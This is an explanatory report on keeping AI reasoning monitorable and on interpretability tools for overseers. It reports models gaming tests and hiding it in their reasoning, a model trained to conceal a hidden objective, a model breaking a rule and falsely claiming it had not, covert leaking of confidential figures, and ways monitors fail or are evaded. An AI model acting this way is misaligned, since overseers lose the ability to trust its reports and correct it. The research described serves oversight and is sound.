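- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the answer.
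- In a process test, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor must predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

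Monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made the model easier to monitor. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, access to GPT-5's reasoning increased monitors' detection rate for hidden side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. An overseer who ignored the reasoning because it is sometimes unfaithful would have caught far fewer of these tasks.

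### Newer models reveal less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the company released Astra in September, applies Guan and colleagues' tests to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, but closer when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
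| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, which gave the monitor little evidence. In a few tests, longer reasoning didn't help the monitor. When researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of the opinion. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so anyone who read only the private reasoning would have missed that acknowledgment.

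The higher score for actions is also not entirely reassuring. In one test, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

Astra can also solve much longer problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on mathematics with no written working, and it solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before the model fails half the time. Its estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved too much of the test set for a confident figure. Using data up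 to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The other half of Korbak's argument has also weakened. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. Six months later, Astra was much better at it. Other models may have changed earlier without anyone noticing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control over its reasoning, but the standard test for this didn't exist when Google released the model.

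Astra's control over its written reasoning has limits. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Written reasoning on long, hard tasks therefore still reveals a good deal, but many tasks that were hard for models a short time ago are now easy.

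These changes seem to come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more unwritten reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and urges every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. If OpenAI and draganover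 are right, developers could lose readable reasoning without being careless. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the team anticipated.

Shorter written reasoning also makes the measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI counts how often a model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. If the count falls, the model may be thinking about graders less, or only writing about them less. For now, such reasoning is still common. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

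### What happens when developers train on the reasoning

Penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning carries the same risk as training against a probe, because the model may just stop writing those thoughts down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of work by Baker and others, reported that penalising bad thoughts left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

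Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model, according to figures Cheng quotes from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. While the model's thoughts were exposed to the training signal, features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, and words about cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheating that happened silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

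If the model cheated 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the number of cheats, it would cheat 126 times in a similar batch at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All cheating | 100 | 126 |
| Cheating the text reveals | 89 | 80 |
| Silent cheating | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who relied on the text would have reported a 10% improvement while cheating rose by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the thoughts weren't exposed to training, the amount of writing about cheating stayed roughly constant. The exposure therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a full-sized model.

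In Christiano's argument for informed oversight, the overseer makes a model safer by using what it knows to score the model during training. But if that knowledge comes from the chain of thought, using it in the scores can make the chain of thought less informative, and a partly informed overseer may end up knowing less than before.

This pressure can be unintentional. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as one cause of reasoning that is harder to monitor, and lists several others. Developers may accidentally include the reasoning in the material they grade. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that earns reward in the answer, such as sounding reasonable, may also spread to the reasoning.

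### Keeping some evidence out of training

The simplest response is to read the reasoning but never score it in training. When a monitor finds that a model cheated, developers can look for and repair the faulty test that rewarded cheating, without penalising the reasoning. Developers have largely endorsed this approach. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it aimed to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. Anthropic (2025) added a note to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought.

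Developers can also use evidence they keep out of training to check the evidence they train on. Suppose they penalise bad actions but never score the model's reasoning, and flagged actions fall from 5% to 1%. If the reasoning still contains plans to cheat on 5% of tasks, the training has mostly taught the model to avoid the flags. Developers lose this check once they start scoring the reasoning too. But leaving it unscored means the overseer can't use the best information about the model's reasons to shape those reasons directly, which is what amplified oversight was meant to do.

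Astra shows that this restraint isn't sufficient. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different reply, which is to train for informative reasoning on purpose. Their method adds a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output. Roughly, this is

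I = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning)

where H measures a reader's uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone who has seen only a loan application thinks the model is equally likely to approve or refuse it. That is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53. Reasoning that tells the reader nothing beyond the prompt supplies 0.

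The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad thoughts, so a model gains nothing by making a bad thought sound innocent. Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or rewarded evading a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

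The weakness is that a text can be very informative about what a model will do without revealing why. If the loan model wrote only "I will refuse", it would supply the full bit and leave the bias hidden. Bakker and Anwar's team does report that the reasoning became more relevant to the answer and more faithful, so the method seems to do better than this in practice. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to evade oversight. It also describes three ways monitoring can fail, all of which need work. A text may lack the necessary information, the information may be hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even when the information is clear. Missing information is the most pressing problem, because reasoning that adds nothing to the prompt can't help a monitor.

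Developers can also have a model reason at greater length. This would close much of the gap between Astra and Sol, but every answer would take more computing. It would not have exposed the influence of the patient's opinion, because in that test Astra's longer reasoning still left it out.

### Reasoning that is not in words

All these replies assume that a model does its hard thinking in text, and a change of architecture could make that false. In a looped transformer, the network runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a word. If the 80-layer model ran its whole stack four times, it could do about 320 steps in a row between words instead of 80. In a more radical design, which researchers call latent reasoning, the model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next, with no words in between. An overseer would have nothing to read unless someone could translate the numbers.

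Press reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses looping. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The changes could still have helped Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, as OpenAI's later study found some architectural changes can do.

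Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May 2026 report, disagreed about whether latent reasoning would largely replace written reasoning. Many thought that training models to be easier to oversee could become a main safeguard as models need written reasoning less. They also disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use, because a model might learn to be open only when it is rewarded for it.

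No single company can ensure that AI reasoning stays monitorable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports about Astra by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts the effects of AI, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

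OpenAI has since published such results, including the unfavourable ones for Astra. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but this commitment will mean little until it says where the limit is. The evidence could come from sources other than written reasoning, and OpenAI is also considering training models to confess and using monitors that read activations. It released Astra despite a "substantial decrease" in monitorability because other tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

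*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report on five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, so that outsiders can find the earliest one to fail. Existing rules require less specific reporting. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a model reasons without writing, those samples will show its answers but not how it reached them.

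## Can knowledge a model does not state be drawn out?

A model may represent something in its activations that it leaves out of its written reasoning. Christiano's definition of universality specifies how much of this knowledge an overseer needs, but not how to get it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at ARC looked for a way to train a model to report facts that it relies on for its predictions but that nobody can see in its output.

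### The vault and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond and has so many moving parts that only an AI can operate them well. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI compares many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

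Some plans may fool the camera. A thief might, for example, fix a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and then take the diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without working out that the picture would be there, so in this sense it knows that the diamond is gone. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all of them.

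The obvious remedy is to attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
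- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates them, and people can't label it correctly because the picture fools them too. If that case got into the training data, they would label it "yes" and reward the simulator. Any other mistake in the labels also favours the simulator, as with the model that learned from the law student's judgments of contracts.

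### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the proposal would fail. The situation only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely.

One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the answer wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100. That reporter would get this case right but still fail when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person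 knows.

The builder could reply by proposing to use AI to teach people about transistors. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all aim at something like this, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire knowledge with fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If developers don't have the resources to produce the explanations, people will still lack some of the predictor's knowledge, and the reporter can simulate the best-informed person that the available resources allow. This is a serious objection to amplified oversight, because it applies even if honest debaters always win.

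Another kind of remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. Suppose it takes 10 million numbers to describe a person's reasoning about the vault and 1 million to translate a small predictor's concepts. The penalty then favours the translator. But a larger predictor might represent the room atom by atom. Translating its concepts might take 100 million numbers, while describing the person's reasoning would still take 10 million, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

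A worst-case solution would have to produce a translator however the predictor represents the world, without correct labels for cases that people can't understand. It would also have to add little to the cost of training, since developers might otherwise skip it. The translator could make mistakes in borderline cases, but it could not give a plainly false answer to a simple question when the predictor has the information to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they feared that a method which worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning.

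The standard may be stricter than necessary. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that working this way could miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. If large networks mostly use human concepts, an ordinary reporter might turn out to be honest. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought this was possible, but that networks might also become harder to understand as they surpassed people.

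### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. Neither a solution nor a proof of impossibility followed. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor found the original problem philosophically sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

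ARC's current plan doesn't need a reporter that answers in words. *Competing with sampling* (2025), an ARC progress report, outlines how the plan would apply to the vault:

1. Engineers make the cameras good enough that the AI can fool them only by deliberately working out how.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, in terms of the AI's internal computation, of why the footage usually looks fine in training.
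3. When the footage looks fine for some other reason, a detector flags the plan.
4. Training penalises plans that the detector flags as well as plans whose footage looks bad.

On an ordinary night, the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief has put up a picture of it, the footage looks the same but has a different cause. The overseer can reject the plan without identifying that cause, so nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts.

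The explanation might be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. ARC intends an algorithm to use it, so the plan could prevent some of the harms that informed oversight targets without any person learning what the AI knows. ARC measures its progress by whether such algorithms can estimate a network's average output as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, in the same computing time. Besides the estimators for random networks mentioned earlier, ARC had made substantial progress by November 2025 on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. The largest language models have many more layers, and training changes all of them.

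Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. He explains in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and if it is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He regards the work as a backup because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

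*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty with the search for explanations. An explanation of limited size has to cover scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance, while leaving out countless other things that don't affect performance either. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers, but didn't promise that they would reassure critics.

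### Looking for truth without labels

Other researchers tried to find truth in a model's activations directly. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of contradictory texts, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". Nobody told the probe which was right, so it had no human answers to imitate. If it gives the two texts probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, training minimises

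(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.0025, and one that outputs 0.5 both times scores 0.25.

Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other feature that is present in one text of a pair and absent from the other. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2023 with a proof and experiments. When they added a meaningless word to one text and a different word to the other, the probe tended to detect the words. When they included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could detect her opinion instead of the truth. It had found the most prominent feature, which in Alice's case was what somebody believed, as with the human simulator.

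### A model with a hidden objective

If researchers plant the hidden fact themselves, they can check whether a method has found it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They built it in two stages:

1. The model read fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
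2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to find it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this apparent success for inside access depended heavily on the training data. In a follow-up, AI agents acting as investigators could find the objective with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fabricated documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents. Auditors of a real model may also have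 its training data, but that data may not contain a document that describes the problem.

### Getting a model to give away a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared ways of extracting simpler secrets. They trained three types of model to use a fact while denying or concealing it:

| Model | What it hides | How it uses the secret |
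|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints so that the user can guess it |
| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives advice that fits |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits | Obeys the instruction |

A smaller model acted as the auditor. It was told what type of secret to look for, and it guessed the secret after reading one exchange and the results of one technique. The baseline was its success rate when it read only the exchange.

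The best techniques used only the model's input and output text. In one, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because it had been trained to keep the secret mostly in its own replies. With these methods, the auditor correctly guessed the gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The methods worked much less well on the Taboo word, which training had strongly suppressed, but asking for the word in another language helped.

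Tools that read activations also beat the baseline for two of the three secrets when the auditor asked directly, but by a smaller margin. One of them, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would be closest to writing at that point. The tools helped less here than on ordinary requests, where the model was using its secret. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for the tools to read. Cywiński and colleagues also applied the tools to the original models, and the results didn't help the auditor, except that the original model could already decode some Base64.

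In an earlier draft of the study, tools that read activations did unrealistically well because the researchers had trained the Taboo and User Gender models on little besides their secrets, which left strong traces throughout the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools' advantage shrank. A planted secret can therefore be much easier to read than one a model acquires over months of varied training.

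### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle begins as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the activations into its prompt in place of certain words and add a question, such as whether the text that produced them is positive. The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations were taken.

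This is very close to the training that Christiano and colleagues first considered for their reporter, since people or software can already supply the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a shortcut that resembles the human simulator. An oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Such an oracle would do well on most tests without revealing anything the text leaves out.

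Planted secrets make this shortcut less useful, because the text doesn't state them. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on the secret-keeping models above, and on models trained to recall the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people when given their names. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with such extra training.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
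|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% for the best other tool that reads activations |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best other tool that reads activations |
| Facts about fictional people (open models) | About 14% | About 5% for an oracle without training |

Another test used models trained to give bad advice. The oracles did about as well as an existing method and usually identified the subject of the advice. Despite the gains, the oracles were wrong most of the time on two of the three tasks in the table. Nobody had trained them to express uncertainty, so they often answered even when they had little evidence. Someone who didn't know the Taboo word might have seen almost four wrong answers for every right one.

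Some of the failures may not be due to the oracle. The models could answer over 80% of open questions about the fictional people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not have held those facts in any clear form. On Claude Haiku 3.5, oracles reached 35%.

The opposite can also happen, when the activations contain knowledge that the oracle can't express. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. It distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, an overseer needs other evidence that the oracle could have reported one.

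### Translation without questions

A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model thought that the user was Russian might say yes because it sounds plausible. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, the pairs of models that turn activations into text and back, avoid this by asking nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how well the rebuilt activations match the originals with

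1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect match scores 1, and the pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good match doesn't prove that the text means what it appears to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The match fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

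They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected behaviour. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The effect is somewhat fragile, since small changes to the original prompt also changed which numbers the model chose.

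A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text discusses only his dynasty. Claims about general themes are more often right than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby points in the text. But the researchers could measure error rates only for claims about the text, which they could check. They have no comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to an overseer.

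Instead, they checked whether signs that Claude suspected a test rose and fell when they should. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. In one test, however, the method found less suspicion than Claude expressed openly, partly because it sampled only 50 points in each long reply. The figures are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude believed it was being tested.

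Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on the model with the hidden objective. AI agents that could talk to the model and read the descriptions sometimes found the objective without access to any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that identified this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't help. But descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the objective. Agents that could search the documents from the model's initial training did well without the descriptions.

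### From planted secrets to a model's own knowledge

The best evidence that these tools can reveal more than planted secrets comes from an unintended fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions showed that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker even before that mention. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

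They couldn't confirm every such reading. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro, a shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that it meant to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone could see that the line was false, but the descriptions are the only evidence of the motive.

Motives are also where a human simulator would be hardest to notice. Before the main training, the researchers had another Claude model read passages and imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. The translating model learned to imitate these guesses, which gave a match of 0.3 to 0.4, and then improved on them by learning to help rebuild the activations. Some of what it writes may still be what Claude would expect a model to think. The later training should correct guesses that make the match worse, but removing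 false claims had only a small and inconsistent effect on it, so this correction is weak.

All the planted secrets were also things that people have words for, such as a colour, a gender or a bias towards chocolate, so these experiments don't test the case that most worried Christiano and colleagues, where the predictor's concepts have no human equivalent. An English description might then omit the concept or replace it with the nearest familiar one. When the match is 0.6 to 0.8, the rebuilt activations lack 20% to 40% of the variation in the originals. Some of that may be unimportant detail, but nobody yet knows how much of it is knowledge that the description left out.

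The secret-keeping models had learned not to say certain things, but hadn't learned to hide them from someone reading their activations, as a model might if developers trained it against such a tool. Even without such training, a tool that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something, and uses a tool that would reveal it 21% of the time, as the oracles did with the Taboo word. If the tool never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%.

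## How much of a large model can be understood?

If a description of a model's activations omits a fifth of what they contain, it may omit the one fact an overseer needs. In a sense, developers already have a complete account of a model, because its weights determine everything it does. But reading a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the model had noticed the polluted river. A useful account has to be much shorter than the weights, or organised so that people can find the part they need.

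Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, divide the work into four steps. A complete account would need all four to succeed fully:

1. Researchers split the model into parts that together reproduce the whole computation.
2. They describe each part well enough to predict when it becomes active, and how strongly.
3. They work out how the parts interact on any input, including inputs they haven't studied.
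4. They change the model and check that the effects match their descriptions.

Nobody has come close to fully understanding a large language model. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure can only be a rough estimate, since researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

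### Concepts as directions

Researchers treat a model's activations at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most of their methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies in that direction. A direction that corresponds to a concept is called a feature.

If every concept had its own neuron, researchers could read off the concepts one neuron at a time. Under superposition, which Olah hoped to undo, concepts outnumber neurons and their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs three concepts:

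| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| River | 1 | 0 |
| Factory | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron now helps represent all three concepts. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When only the river is present, the totals are 1 for the river and −0.5 for each of the others, so only the river registers. When the factory and the invoice are both present, the two neurons' activations are −1 and 0, and the factory and the invoice each read 0.5 instead of 1.

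The concepts interfere with each other only slightly when few are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimises

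‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

- x is the list of activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with its length fixed at 1, and c is a constant starting point.
- fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. It can't be negative, and for most features it is zero.
- λ is the price of using features.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises long explanations. Suppose one explanation uses two features with a total strength of 5 and leaves an error of 0.4, while another uses 20 features with a total strength of 9 and leaves an error of 0.1. If λ is 0.1, they score 0.9 and 1.0, so training pushes towards the shorter one, which has the lower score. If λ is 0.05, they score 0.65 and 0.55, so training pushes towards the more accurate one.

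Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They hope that the directions that allow short, accurate reconstructions are also the ones the model uses. But the dictionary is partly a product of the method. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and, using a close relative of the autoencoder, found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and a larger dictionary divided the concept more finely.

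The reconstructions also lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activations at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that loss, the usual measure of prediction error, can make such damage look small, because an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

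Even a feature with a convincing name may mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and other tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If one meaningless feature in 100,000 looked like a concept by chance, a dictionary of 30 million meaningless features would contain 300 that did.

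For these reasons, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind judged autoencoders by a practical task in 2025. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training.

| What the probe could use | Result |
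|---|---|
| All the activations | Nearly perfect, even on the new prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't fit the training prompts |
| About 20 features | Fitted the training prompts but did clearly worse on the new ones |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some information about harmful intent.

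The autoencoder did reveal a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found flaws of this kind about as well.

The test left out one possible advantage of autoencoders over probes. A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, but an autoencoder's feature dictionary might contain something nobody thought to label. Still, harmful intent is one of the first things an overseer would look for, and a dictionary that lacks a usable feature for it can't be close to complete.

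### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't explain how a model arrived at an answer. For that, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to a single output word. This is close to what amplified oversight needs, since it concerns the reasons behind one output. The researchers build a graph as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, which reads what goes into the model's layers of neurons and predicts what comes out. Like an autoencoder, it uses a few features at a time from a large dictionary.
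2. They run the prompt and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation times the strength of the connection. An activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
4. They remove whatever has little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand.
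5. They suppress or strengthen those features in the original model to see whether the graph was right.

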